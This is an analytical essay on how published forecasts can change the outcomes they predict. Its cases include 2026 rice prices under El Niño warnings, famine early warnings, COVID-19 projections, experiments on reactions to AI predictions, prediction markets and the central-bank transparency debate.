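Rice was cheap when the El Niño forecasts arrived. The FAO's rice price index had dropped in October 2025 to its lowest level since December 2021. In May 2026 the Thai weather service gave a 61% chance that El Niño would develop by July and last until the end of the year.

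Thai exporters said the forecast was already changing what governments bought. In The Star's *El Nino fears push rice importers to build stocks*, Chukiat Opaswong of the Thai Rice Exporters Association said Malaysia was expanding its reserve from three months' supply to nine. He expected the Philippines to import up to 6.5 million tonnes, almost double the previous year's total. The price of Thai rice had risen from $350–370 a tonne to about $408.

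His members sell rice and benefit if buyers fear a shortage. In the same article, Thailand's Office of Agricultural Economics expected prices to fall because supply exceeded demand, and said the Philippines and Indonesia had enough rice in reserve and had slowed their purchases. But the Philippine agriculture secretary later told S&P Global that the country needed to import only 3.6–3.8 million tonnes in 2026 and that anything more would mainly go into buffer stocks. If it imported 6.5 million tonnes, over 40% would be for the stockpile. S&P Global's own forecast was 5.6 million tonnes for the year to June 2027.

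India's rice export price hardly moved at first. S&P Global assessed standard Indian white rice at $341 a tonne in early June, up $5 from a month earlier, and at $353 in early August. Thai rice of the same grade fell from $460 to $439 over the same two months, even though the El Niño warnings continued.

Brajabasi (2026), in *Rice prices rise in south India amid concerns over this season's rainfall*, reported that retail rice prices in southern India had risen by up to 14% between May and July. By early November, the monsoon had brought nearly 13% less rain than normal, and industry officials told Reuters they expected the largest fall in production in almost 20 years. In Free Press Journal's *India's Rice Exporters Dodge Immediate Restrictions*, the exporters' federation said that one common grade of white rice had risen from 28.25 to 33 rupees a kilogram in a month, a 17% increase that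 some headlines applied to Indian rice in general. Export prices reached a 19-month high.

The government responded by doubling its target for sales from its reserves to private traders to 5 million tonnes for the financial year. It had already sold 2.5 million tonnes, compared with 1.1 million by the same point a year earlier. It also allowed five southern states to cap how much rice traders hold. According to Prokerala's *Govt tightens oversight on rice stocks* (2026), the government ordered traders, shops and millers nationwide to declare their stocks every Friday.

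On 25 November the exporters' federation expected no export curbs for at least a month, but warned that another large price rise could lead to duties. Amar Ujala (2026), a Hindi daily, reported that the government was considering a duty of up to 30% on non-basmati rice and might decide in December. Jagran (2026), another Hindi daily, reported that the government was considering a 20% duty on broken rice and some premium varieties. So in late November India had rising prices and a worrying harvest, as it did when it banned exports in 2023, but it had not yet imposed a ban.

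### Separating the forecast from the weather and the war

The timing suggests that the weather mattered more in India than the El Niño forecast did. The forecast was public by May, yet the export price rose only about 5% from early May to early August. The 17% rise in a domestic price came in one month in the autumn, after the rain had fallen short.

The two causes overlap, though. A dry August can affect the price in August only because people expect a smaller harvest later, and that expectation is itself a forecast. Traders seem to have given much more weight to crop estimates made once people could measure the rain than to a seasonal forecast made before the monsoon. That is reasonable, because India can have a good harvest in an El Niño year, as it did in 2023.

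The rise in Thai prices in the spring looks more like an effect of the forecast, since the weather had not yet damaged the crop. But it came in the same weeks as the fuel and fertiliser shock, which pushed prices up. The war also cut demand for Thai rice by closing off the Iraqi market, which normally buys nearly a million tonnes a year, according to The Nation Thailand. Because the two pushed the price in opposite directions, the $40–60 increase does not measure the forecast's effect.

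In April, S&P Global reported that high fuel and fertiliser costs were reducing rice production in the Philippines and that El Niño was adding to the problem. It expected the country's smallest crop in six years. Some of the imports that Thai exporters attributed to El Niño were therefore replacing rice that Filipino farmers had found too expensive to grow.

Those costs probably explain less in India, where the government fixes the retail price of urea. Gas shortages did force some Indian fertiliser plants to cut production, so farmers may still have had trouble finding urea. Demand also contributed to higher rice prices. Jagran attributed the high export price to expensive paddy (unmilled rice), a stronger rupee and steady buying from Africa, and webindia123's *Broken rice exports under threat* (2026) mentions growing purchases by ethanol makers. The stronger rupee helps explain why Indian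 rice cost more in dollars, but not why it cost more in rupees in India.

Bangladesh may offer the clearest example of expectations raising prices, though even this case is mixed. The Daily Star's *Rice prices rise on flood damage, import fears* (2026) reports that traders there blamed a week of rising prices in July partly on uncertainty about imports from India. India had imposed no restrictions, but floods had damaged Bangladeshi crops and seedbeds at the same time.

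### When early warning prevents a shortage

The case for publishing shortage forecasts is that they give governments time to prepare. In 2026, Indonesian farmers planted early because of the El Niño risk, as To Vima reported in June, and Malaysia and the Philippines could build reserves while rice was still fairly cheap. Such preparations can make a forecast self-defeating in a useful way, by helping to prevent the shortage it predicted.

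Much of the calm had other causes. India's state reserves stood at a record 68.43 million tonnes on 1 June, about five times the official target, according to bne IntelliNews' *India's rice surplus to fuel record exports amid global supply worries*. Several good harvests in a row had built up those reserves. Thai reservoirs were at their highest for a decade. India exported more rice in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while the forecasts were in the news. Tobin Gorey, a commodities consultant quoted by To Vima, thought the El Niño forecast would have affected prices differently if world supplies had been tight.

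The export-tax model makes his point more precise. Suppose rice costs $350 a tonne, and a forecast persuades importers to build reserves, which raises the price to $390. Exporters tax exports to protect their consumers only when the price goes above $400, so none do so yet. The next harvest is poor. Without reserves, the price would rise to $440, and export taxes would then push it to $500. If importers can keep the price at $400 by drawing on their reserves and buying less, no exporter imposes a tax. Importers have then paid an extra $40 a tonne in the first year to save $100 a tonne in the second. If they had waited to stockpile until rice was already at $400, their buying would have triggered the taxes and pushed the price to $500.

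Whether a stockpiling purchase prevents a crisis or causes one depends mainly on how close the price already is to the level at which exporting governments ban exports. A forecast made six months before a possible shortage is therefore usually safer than one made six weeks before, even if the later forecast is more accurate.

Large reserves help only if their owner is willing to sell. Japan's rice did not help the world market in 2008 until officials indicated that they might release it. India held roughly three times its target reserve in July 2023 but still banned exports, which suggests that its government was responding more to retail prices than to the size of its stocks. So far in 2026, it has preferred to sell from its reserves. If it imposes a duty in December, after starting the year with record stocks, importers will have less reason to be reassured by such stocks in the future.

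An early warning can also help an importer by persuading exporters to make promises. Evenett and colleagues propose that willing governments commit in advance to keep trade in food, fuel and fertiliser open in a crisis, and that any restriction be public, temporary and partial. A partial restriction would be less likely than a ban to produce the jump in the two-ban example. But a government is most tempted to break such a promise when importers most need it kept.

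### Whether AI forecasts played a part

Press reports on the 2026 rice market cite weather services, agricultural agencies, traders and exporters' associations. They do not attribute any government's purchases or export limits to an AI forecast. AI may still have contributed less visibly, because some weather services now use AI models alongside older ones. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers to help them decide when to plant. Such forecasts can improve harvests directly, but there is no good evidence yet that they affect rice prices or trade policy.

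A published forecast of the next export ban could be self-fulfilling. Suppose a forecasting agent with a good record had announced in late November that India had a 60% chance of restricting rice exports by the end of January. Foreign buyers would probably have hurried to order before any restrictions began, as they did in 2023. Their orders would have raised the domestic price, and the exporters' federation had just warned that a higher domestic price could bring restrictions.

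Exporters might have reacted in the opposite way. The federation was already advising its members not to accumulate stock and to be careful about long fixed-price contracts. A 60% forecast would have given them another reason to sell what they held. If they had sold it at home, the domestic price would have fallen and a ban would have become less likely. The government might also have released more rice to prove the forecast wrong. Nobody has measured these reactions, so it is uncertain whether the forecast would have made a ban more or less likely.

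A forecast of a rice shortage could change the price for every importing country even if it reached only the trade ministries in Delhi, Bangkok and Hanoi, whereas it would have to reach thousands of households to empty the shops. Giordani and colleagues found that large exporters drive most of the multiplier, and only a handful of countries export rice on that scale.

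## How to tell whether a forecast changed the outcome

A famine warning succeeds if it brings enough food in time to prevent the famine, but the forecast then looks wrong. After a false alarm, the record also shows a high forecast risk of famine and no famine. To tell the two apart, we need to know what would have happened if nobody had published the forecast.

### Famine warnings that did not come true

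In September 2022, FSNAU's *Famine (IPC Phase 5) is expected in parts of Bay Region* (2022) warned of famine in two Somali districts and among displaced people in the town of Baidoa between October and December. (Phase 5 is the worst level on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, the scale used by governments and aid agencies.) The warning applied only if significant aid failed to reach the people most in need. *Somalia Famine Projection* (2022), from the American-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), assumed more specifically that nobody would deliver food aid in November or December.

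Aid arrived, and in December the IPC Famine Review Committee's *Somalia* (2022) put the same areas in Phase 4, one level below famine, and commended local communities and aid agencies for expanding their response. This outcome neither refutes nor confirms the September forecast, which predicted famine if no aid came. Nor does it show that the forecast prompted the aid, since donors could also see the surveys of hunger and malnutrition behind it. The Irish Times' *Somalia in crisis but not yet at famine levels* (2022) reported that 214,000 people were still in Phase 5 conditions and that the IPC now projected famine for April to June.

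A March 2024 projection for Gaza caused a much angrier argument. The IPC Famine Review Committee said that famine was imminent in the north. Israel rejected the analysis and questioned its methods, according to the BBC's *'High risk' of famine in Gaza persists, new UN-backed report says* (2024). In June, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2024) found that the available evidence did not indicate famine, because more food had entered than it had assumed and health, water and nutrition services had expanded. Vos, Gustafson and colleagues wrote in *Risk of famine remains high in Gaza* that the extra food had effectively averted the worst case.

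Even the outcome was in doubt, because the committee said the evidence was too uncertain to determine whether northern Gaza had passed the famine thresholds in April. FDD's *Expert Panel Rejects Claims of Famine in Northern Gaza* (2024), from a Washington think tank, presented the committee's review as a rejection. The rise in food deliveries is a good reason not to count the March projection as a simple error, but none of these accounts shows how much of the extra food came because of the projection.

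Evaluations of famine forecasts usually count how often a projection matches the later assessment. *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) found that FEWS NET was right 84% of the time in 25 countries. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (Bertetti, Agnolucci and colleagues, 2024) put its accuracy at 78%. In Somalia, the research institute HeiGIT found that projections matched only 61.8% of the time for FEWS NET and 64.5% for the IPC. According to Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action*, both systems tended to overpredict severe hunger. Exaggerated forecasts would produce that pattern, but so would accurate forecasts if the worst warnings brought the most aid and that aid reduced hunger.

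FEWS NET avoids part of this problem by forecasting need as well as hunger. It counts people as in need if they would probably be in crisis without food aid, even if aid is keeping them out of it. Sending food cannot make the forecast of need wrong. But nobody can observe how many people would have gone hungry without aid, so anyone checking the forecast has to estimate that number.

### How accuracy scores pick the wrong forecaster

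Suppose a donor has to choose a famine forecaster for 100 districts. Without aid, 20 of the districts have a 90% chance of famine and the other 80 have a 5% chance. The donor sends food wherever the forecast is above 50%, which cuts the chance of famine to 10%. One forecaster knows the risk in every district and publishes it. The other knows only the average, and says 22% everywhere, so no food goes out. Lower Brier scores are better:

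| Forecaster | Expected famines | Brier score on what happens | Brier score on what would happen without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows each district's risk | 6 | 0.184 | 0.056 |
| Says 22% everywhere | 22 | 0.172 | 0.172 |

A donor who chose by the usual score would pick the forecaster who knows almost nothing, and 16 more districts would have a famine. If both forecasters worked on the same districts at the same time, the comparison would be even more misleading. The first forecaster's warnings would bring the aid, and the second would score 0.082 because the aid made its low forecasts look accurate. The last column ranks them correctly, but the donor cannot calculate it from the famines that occur.

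A harmful forecast can score well in the same way. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 90% chance of dying, and doctors respond by withdrawing treatment that would have saved half of them. All the patients die, and the model's Brier score is 0.01, which is nearly perfect. Had the doctors ignored the forecast, half the patients would have lived, but the score would have worsened to 0.41 and the hospital would have looked for a better model.

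### Checking what a COVID-19 projection assumed

Epidemic modellers have thought about this problem a good deal, because critics accused them of false alarms in 2020. On 16 March that year, a team at Imperial College London released Report 9, which projected that demand for intensive care would far exceed British capacity. According to *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021), the government's scientific advisers discussed Report 9 that day and recommended immediate school closures two days later. Within days, the government abandoned its earlier strategy and adopted nearly all the team's measures. The epidemic then stayed well below what the model had projected without those measures, and some critics called the model too pessimistic.

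Van Basshuysen and colleagues reply that Report 9 contained projections, which describe what would happen under stated conditions, rather than predictions. Publishing the report changed which conditions came about, as intended, so the gap between the worst projection and the actual epidemic does not count against the model. This is right, but anyone who raises a false alarm can offer the same defence. One team predicted 96,000 deaths in Sweden by 1 July 2020, but the country recorded 5,689, according to *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work*. Sweden never imposed a general lockdown. Swedes did become more cautious, but it is hard to believe that caution alone prevented more than 90,000 deaths in a few months.

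A fairer method is to score a projection only if its assumptions came true. In one set of projections for 72 places, the actual number of diagnosed cases fell within the projected range in only 27. *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy of model forecasts* tested 17 possible explanations, and the only statistically significant one was whether the modellers had correctly assumed what the government would do next. The odds of a successful projection were about 15 times higher when they had, although with so few places the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 209.

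The American COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub applied this method more thoroughly. Its teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths under four scenarios at a time, such as high or low vaccination combined with a more or less infectious variant. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, discarded every week after an unexpected variant had taken over, then kept the scenarios closest to what had happened, which left 31% of the original material. In the remaining weeks, the combined model's 95% ranges for hospital admissions contained the true figure 80% of the time, compared with 42% for a typical single model. The combined model was overconfident, but much less so than the individual models.

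Howerton and colleagues could check the scenarios' assumptions about vaccination and variants much better than those about restrictions, which they could not check at all in three of the rounds. An alarming projection is most likely to change restrictions, so the evaluation is weakest where forecasts probably have the most influence.

The method also fails if people react to the forecast directly. Boeken and colleagues state exactly what their separate forecasts for each action require. If Y is the outcome, A the action and F the forecast, then

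P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where do(F) means that somebody publishes F. They call an outcome that meets this condition forecast-invariant. In their distancing example, forecasts of a 0% chance of an outbreak with distancing and 100% without it are both correct, whichever the officials choose.

The real epidemic did not meet that condition. Many people cut their contacts before governments ordered them to, and reading about Report 9 may have been one reason. If it was, what would happen without a lockdown depended partly on whether a frightening forecast had been published. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman and colleagues, 2021) found that the Imperial model substantially overestimated transmission even within four weeks, and suggested that people's and governments' reactions to worsening conditions explain this.

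Misjudging such a record can do harm. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think that scepticism about the spring projections may have been one reason the British government refused its advisers' request for a short lockdown in autumn 2020. Recording assumptions in advance would help settle such arguments sooner. FEWS NET's analysts already write down their assumptions about what will happen to household food and income. Button (2026), in *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises*, says that the network is organising these assumptions into databases and using language models to extract causal links from thousands of old reports. An evaluator could then check whether the expected food aid arrived before checking whether famine occurred.

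### Why a perfect record proves nothing about influence

Even if every assumption is on record, it may be impossible to isolate the forecast's effect. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* points out that Report 9 came out when signs of the epidemic were already widespread. The government might have acted because of the report, rising case numbers, or both.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, analyse this problem for predictions about individuals. They want to find

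M(x, p) = E[Y | X = x, do(p)],

the average outcome for cases with data x if the forecaster publishes p. This is the response function with a separate curve for each kind of case. They prove that if the forecast is a fixed function of the data, nobody can recover M from the records without further assumptions, because each x has only ever appeared with one p.

Suppose a forecaster looks only at the harvest, and for each percentage point of crop shortfall adds three points to the published chance of a rice shortage. A 10% shortfall always leads to a forecast of 30%, and shortages follow 30% of the time. The record is perfectly calibrated, and at least three explanations fit it equally well:

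| Effect of each point of crop shortfall | Effect of each point of the forecast | Chance of shortage after the usual 30% forecast | Chance if the forecaster published 40% instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | none | 30% | 30% |
| 1.5 points | 0.5 points | 30% | 35% |
| none | 1 point | 30% | 40% |

The forecast has no influence in the first row, while in the last row a poor harvest matters only because people read about it in the forecast. More years of the same data would not help distinguish these cases, because harvest and forecast would still move together exactly.

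The difference matters when the forecaster changes its method. Suppose the middle row is true and a new model's forecasts typically differ from the old model's by 20 points. An analyst who had learned from the old records how harvests lead to shortages, without allowing for the forecast, would then be wrong by about half that, or 10 points.

### Four ways to separate the forecast from the facts

The most reliable solution is to vary the forecast randomly. The forecaster could toss a coin before each publication to decide whether to add or subtract five points. Cases with the same harvest would then have different forecasts purely by chance. If the middle row is true, shortages will be five points more common after the higher forecasts. Reliably detecting a difference that small takes about 1,300 forecasts of each kind. Adding or subtracting 20 points would reduce this to about 80 but mislead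 readers much more.

The result applies only to forecasts within the range the forecaster tried. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also mention ethical and commercial objections to randomizing forecasts. A lender that published random credit scores would in effect be charging people random interest rates, which regulation currently rules out. The counterfactual oracle is another version of the same experiment. It hides some of its forecasts at random, which allows a comparison between publishing a forecast and publishing nothing, rather than between two published forecasts.

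A fixed cut-off can substitute for random assignment. Suppose a forecaster issues a red alert whenever the chance of a shortage is above 60%. Districts at 59% and 61% should be almost identical apart from the alert. If shortages follow in 55% of the districts just below the cut-off and 40% of those just above it, the alert probably prevented some. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It measures the effect of an alert near 60%, including any aid that comes with it. The result is a poor guide to the effect of an alert at 90%, unless alerts change the risk of a shortage by the same amount whatever the harvest. If analysts raise the forecasts for borderline districts to get them aid, the two groups are no longer alike and the comparison fails.

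A third, less familiar method can reveal a forecast's influence from the shape of the outcomes, if the forecast follows a more complicated curve than the direct effect of the facts. Suppose crop shortfalls of 10%, 20% and 30% lead to forecasts of a 10%, 40% and 90% chance of shortage, and shortages follow in 15%, 40% and 75% of cases. A straight line through the first two forecasts would reach 70% at the third, so the actual forecast is 20 points above the line. The third shortage rate is 10 points above the line through the first two rates. If the harvest's direct effect is a straight line, the forecast must account for those 10 points, so each point of forecast adds half a point of risk. But very bad harvests may cause disproportionately many shortages on their own, which would produce the same curve without any influence from the forecast. This method is therefore much less convincing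 than randomizing by coin toss.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested all three methods on US census income data, with simulated effects of predictions added. With each method, an ordinary learning algorithm could predict outcomes under a new forecaster. When the old forecasts were a fixed function of the data and none of the three conditions held, giving the algorithm those forecasts made its predictions worse. These results confirm the mathematics, but they don't show how strongly real people respond to predictions, because the effects were simulated.

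Staggering a forecast's release is often a more practical way to measure its effect. A forecaster could publish in some regions a month before others, choosing the order at random. Suppose that in the first month hoarding rises from 10% to 18% of households in the early regions and from 11% to 14% in the others. The forecast then accounts for about five of the eight points in the early regions. This works only if the forecast doesn't affect the late regions during that month. A rice trader there could read it online, and a rise in wholesale prices would affect every region. The comparison would then miss part of the effect.

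All four methods need a record of what people saw and when, which is not always available. Friedman and colleagues had to leave out the vast majority of COVID-19 models because the developers had not released dated versions of their forecasts.

### An AI that always made the same prediction

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports the best experiments on how people react to AI predictions. The experiments use Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory in which a participant can take either box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only box B, and nothing if it has predicted they will take both. Since the prediction is already final, taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only box B. Someone who believes the AI can foresee their choice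 may still take only box B, expecting it to contain $3.

In the first experiment, 41% of participants gave up the certain dollar when they thought an AI had filled box B, compared with 26% when they thought a random wheel had. In the second, with 601 people, about 43% gave it up with an AI and 15% with a random generator. Chatting to the AI beforehand made no difference. Naito and Shirado assigned people to the two versions at random, so the belief that an AI had made a prediction changed what they chose, even though no AI had predicted anything. In hypothetical stories about job interviews, phone plans and freelance work, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI.

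The fourth experiment, with 201 people, is closest to a repeated public forecast. Participants played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each one. The AI always predicted that half of them would take one box and that the other half would take both. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

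Nearly all of the improvement came from the group for whom the AI always predicted two boxes. By the last round, about 69% of them were taking both, while only about half of the other group took the one box that the AI predicted. The 69% figure may overstate the influence of the forecast itself, because the prediction also determined the payout. People in that group kept finding box B empty, and anyone who noticed would take both boxes to get at least the dollar from box A, whether or not they thought the AI could foresee anything.

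The fair comparison is between the two groups in the last round, when about 69% of one and 51% of the other took both boxes. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute that 18-point gap to the AI's predictions and the payments that came with them. Isolating the effect of the predictions would have required a group that played five rounds with the same boxes and payments but no mention of AI. The participants changed their behavior, but someone who looked only at the accuracy figures would wrongly conclude that the AI was learning to predict them.

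### Election forecasts and prediction markets

Election forecasts could affect turnout because they often give a candidate's chance of winning, which sounds much more decisive than a vote share. If a candidate is forecast to get 52% of the vote, with a standard deviation of two points, her chance of winning is 84%. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes found in experiments that people shown a chance of winning were more certain of the result than those shown a vote share. In a game where voting cost money, players voted less when the odds were lopsided.

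Because Westwood, Messing and Lelkes chose which forecasts people saw, their experiments are good evidence that such forecasts can discourage voting. Their evidence from the 2016 presidential election is weaker. Americans who expected a decisive result were less likely to report voting, but people who care little about politics might both expect an easy win and stay at home.

A small effect on turnout could matter if it fell on one side. Suppose 4% of the leader's supporters stay home because of the 84% forecast, and none of her opponent's do. Her expected vote share drops from 52% to 51%, and her chance of winning falls to about 69%. If the same percentage of each candidate's supporters stayed home, turnout would fall but her expected share and chance of winning would not change.

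Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, publish probabilities continuously. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that these prices influence donors, journalists and party leaders more than ordinary voters, because those groups need to guess what everybody else will do. On the market Polymarket, the probability that Joe Biden would withdraw from the 2024 presidential race rose from about 19% before his debate with Donald Trump to about 50% the next day. He withdrew three and a half weeks later. But the donors who saw the price had also seen the debate, which could have influenced them and the price independently. Nechepurenko avoids saying that the market caused the panic after the debate.

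He proposes a "signal credibility index" to predict which price moves will influence people. It multiplies three numbers, which measure how well a move lasts, how much traders bet in the same direction, and how many traders take part. The price of a bet on Trump jumped by 11 cents on the dollar after both the debate and the assassination attempt. Four hours later, the debate jump had shrunk to 2 cents and the assassination attempt jump had not shrunk, so the index was about 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the assassination attempt.

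The index is a reasonable way to rate signals, but it does not measure their influence. Nechepurenko had no figures for how concentrated the bets were and assumed a moderate level each time. He defines influence as the change in the outcome for each change in the price, but does not estimate it. The debate is also hard to interpret, because the index predicts weak effects on party leaders, yet they soon persuaded their candidate to withdraw. Either the market had little influence on them or the index underestimated it.

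The most influential forecast is also not necessarily the most accurate. Nechepurenko cites a comparison by Clinton and Huang, who found that the most visible platform in 2024 was the least accurate. If donors follow the best-known forecast, it could affect events more than a more accurate one does.

### Prices that move after a forecast

A forecast's influence should be easiest to see in financial prices, because the exact time of every trade is on record. If a bank's shares fall 4% in the ten minutes after somebody publishes a forecast of its failure, and the shares of similar banks fall 1%, the forecast probably caused about three percentage points of the fall. The test is much weaker over a whole day, because other news arrives. In April 2024, for example, the market-implied chance of a cut in American interest rates that June fell from roughly 50% to 19.4% in a single day, after new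 inflation figures came out. Those figures would have moved bond prices even if nobody had calculated the probability.

El Niño forecasts are a useful test because they cannot affect the Pacific Ocean, only people's reactions to it. *Climate and Commodity Prices* (Lefkovitz, 2013), an undergraduate thesis, found that new forecasts did not seem to move farm prices immediately but did predict later changes, most clearly for sugar, palm oil, rubber and soybean oil. Lefkovitz concluded that traders were slow to react, but an accurate forecast would predict later prices even if no trader read it, because drought caused by El Niño would eventually raise them. The study is therefore better evidence that the forecasts had little immediate influence than that they had a delayed one. It also covers only ten years, or two to three El Niño cycles.

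The delay between drought and harvest can help separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the weather. Palm trees yield less fruit 6 to 24 months after dry weather, so most of the damage from the 2026 El Niño should come in 2027. A price rise in June 2026 would have to come from something other than lost harvests, such as expectations. Forecasters that month gave a 97–98% chance that El Niño would last through the year. Foster, Dalheimer and Ubilava (2026) wrote in *El Niño 2026*, also in June, that palm and soybean oil futures already included the risk, but they did not estimate how much it had added to prices. The war in Iran and new American biofuel rules were raising demand for vegetable oil at the same time, which makes the forecast's effect hard to isolate, as the war did in the 2026 rice market.

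In February 2026, news reports linked a fall in share prices to a scenario about AI from the investment research firm Citrini Research. To show that the scenario caused the fall, we would need to know that prices began to move when investors first read it, that no other important news came out at the same time, and that companies it named fell further than similar companies it did not name. A fall on the next trading day is consistent with influence but does not prove it. Investors had other reasons to worry about AI that month, and journalists explaining a market fall tend to mention whatever document is being widely discussed.

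Even a clear effect on share prices would not make the scenario self-fulfilling. Prices can fall because investors learn something or become frightened, while the events in the scenario remain as likely as before. Falling prices might make those events more likely if companies responded by cutting staff and buying AI instead, or less likely if governments became alarmed and intervened. The scenario is also a human forecast about AI, so it is not evidence about forecasts that AI systems make.

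Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities may have a slower influence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasting models based on computing power increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI. If an early date attracts money for more computing power, the date could move closer. This is plausible, but investors and forecasters watch the same chips and new AI models, so their optimism would rise together even if neither group influenced the other. As with the rice forecaster, we can observe only one world, and the forecasts don't vary at random.

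No documented case from 2025 or 2026 passes this test for a forecast made by an AI system. The closest precedent is older and comes from Zillow, an American property site whose automated estimates affect what homes sell for, according to research cited by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues. A property site can test for this effect more easily than a forecaster of bank runs can, because it publishes estimates for many homes, many of which sell. It could compare similar homes whose estimates differ by chance, while a forecaster of bank runs may wait years for a second case.

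## How an influential forecasting agent should publish

A company whose AI forecasts may be causing bank runs could wait years for proof, and in the meantime it has to decide what to publish. Some people think it should publish everything, because an unpublished forecast still reaches the company's staff, its clients and any officials it briefs. If they learn in May that rice will be short in August, they can buy in May, while everyone else pays the higher price in August. Publishing the forecast removes that advantage and lets outsiders check the forecaster's record.

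Others would also publish, but they want forecasts that stay correct however people react, or a way of releasing them that is less likely to start a rush. They would not publish a bare probability of disaster.

The most cautious approach would be to withhold some forecasts or limit who sees them. Unlike a wrong forecast of rain, which does little harm, a wrong forecast of a bank run can destroy a sound bank, and a correction the next day will not restore it.

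### The dispute over central-bank transparency

Economists have already had much of this argument about central banks, most famously in three papers that share the main title *Social Value of Public Information*. In the first, Morris and Shin (2002) assume that people want their decisions to fit the facts but also to be close to everyone else's. Suppose that rice traders are estimating the next harvest. Each has a private estimate x and sees a public forecast y. If r is the weight a trader puts on matching the others, and 1 − r the weight on getting the harvest right, the trader acts on

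(αy + (1 − r)βx) / (α + (1 − r)β).

Here α is the precision of the public forecast and β is the precision of the private estimate, where precision is one divided by the variance of the errors. A trader with r = 0 weights the two by precision alone. A higher r shifts weight to the public forecast, as it did for the mutual fund's investors.

Suppose private estimates are typically off by 10% and r is three quarters:

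| Typical error of the public forecast | Weight it deserves | Weight traders give it | Typical error in traders' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no forecast) | – | – | 10.0% |
| 28% | 11% | 33% | 11.5% |
| 14% | 33% | 67% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 80% | 8.2% |
| 7% | 67% | 89% | 6.4% |

The worst forecast in the table contains useful information, and if traders gave it the 11% weight it warrants, their typical error would fall to 9.4%. They give it three times that weight and end up worse off than with no forecast. No trader is being foolish, but in this model one trader's gain from guessing the others' decisions is another's loss, so the group gets nothing in return for the extra error.

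Morris and Shin conclude that an authority should publish only if its information is good enough, and that the better informed people already are, the higher this standard should be. They mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly ones were unsettling financial markets. They also worry that people who rely on public forecasts will stop doing their own research.

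Svensson (2006) accepted the mathematics but disputed the conclusion. In the same model, making a public forecast slightly more precise can do harm only if the variance of its errors is more than eight times that of private estimates. He thought this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on analysis than any private firm. If the public forecast and private estimates are equally precise, publishing is clearly better than silence, as the table shows. Complete silence is also impossible in practice, because some public information always exists.

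In their reply, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions but noted that the precision needed to justify publishing at all can be high. The public forecast has to be more than 2r − 1 times as precise as private estimates. That threshold is half the private precision when r is 0.75 and 90% of it when r is 0.95.

They also dropped the assumption that everyone's errors are independent. In their example, people's own information shares an error, such as a mistaken conventional wisdom, and one of the central bank's two sources contains the same error at double strength. By using both sources, the bank halves the expected squared error of its announcement, from 1 to 0.5. But people who hear this better announcement have an expected squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.35 after the worse one, because it repeats a mistake they have already made. Svensson thought it more realistic that the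 bank's source would contain no more of the shared error than people's own information does, in which case the better announcement does help.

The two sides therefore disagree mostly about facts: how accurate public forecasts are compared with what people already know, how much people want to match each other, and how many errors they share. Later papers have not settled the disagreement. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) finds that more precise public information always improves the worst case. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, find that the case against publishing becomes considerably stronger if the central bank can also act on the economy directly. This makes sense, since a bank that can act on its own information has less need to share it.

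Svensson's side of the argument seems stronger for a harvest forecast, because the best AI systems forecast about as well as superforecasters, and so better than most rice buyers. The danger is that an AI system that draws on the same news as its readers may make the same mistake they do and publish a probability that reinforces it.

The model applies much less well to forecasts of a bank run, because it assumes that the forecast cannot change the fact being predicted, such as the size of the harvest. A 90% forecast that causes the run it predicts is accurate, so it would meet any accuracy threshold.

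### Telling only some people

Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, propose a compromise in which an authority is always as precise as it can be but sometimes tells only part of the public. Those who hear the forecast make better decisions, and they have less reason to give it too much weight because they know that many others have not heard it. In *Can central banks talk too much*, they limit partial release to forecasts at most twice as precise as private information and conclude that more precise ones should go to everyone.

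They suggest giving less precise information in speeches, to selected newspapers, at irregular times or at a price that not everybody will pay. They concede that a democracy cannot keep its most important information from part of the public. They also expect recipients to keep the information to themselves, because they value their advantage over other traders more than better coordination. This secrecy helps the scheme work, but it is also what advocates of full publication complain about. An AI company that sells forecasts to subscribers already limits publicity in this way, though for its own reasons.

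A forecast's effect also depends on who receives it. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) finds that people respond to a public forecast in proportion to how central they are in their network. At a bank like SVB, where a few large, well-connected depositors held much of the money, a forecast sent only to them could do more damage than one sent only to thousands of small savers.

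### A separate forecast for each action

A conditional forecast gives a separate probability for each action people might take. It can be correct even when no single probability can be. In the epidemic example, Boeken and colleagues have the forecaster publish a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The officials choose distancing because it has the lower probability, and there is no outbreak. Publishing the forecasts affects only the officials' choice, which the forecasts do not predict.

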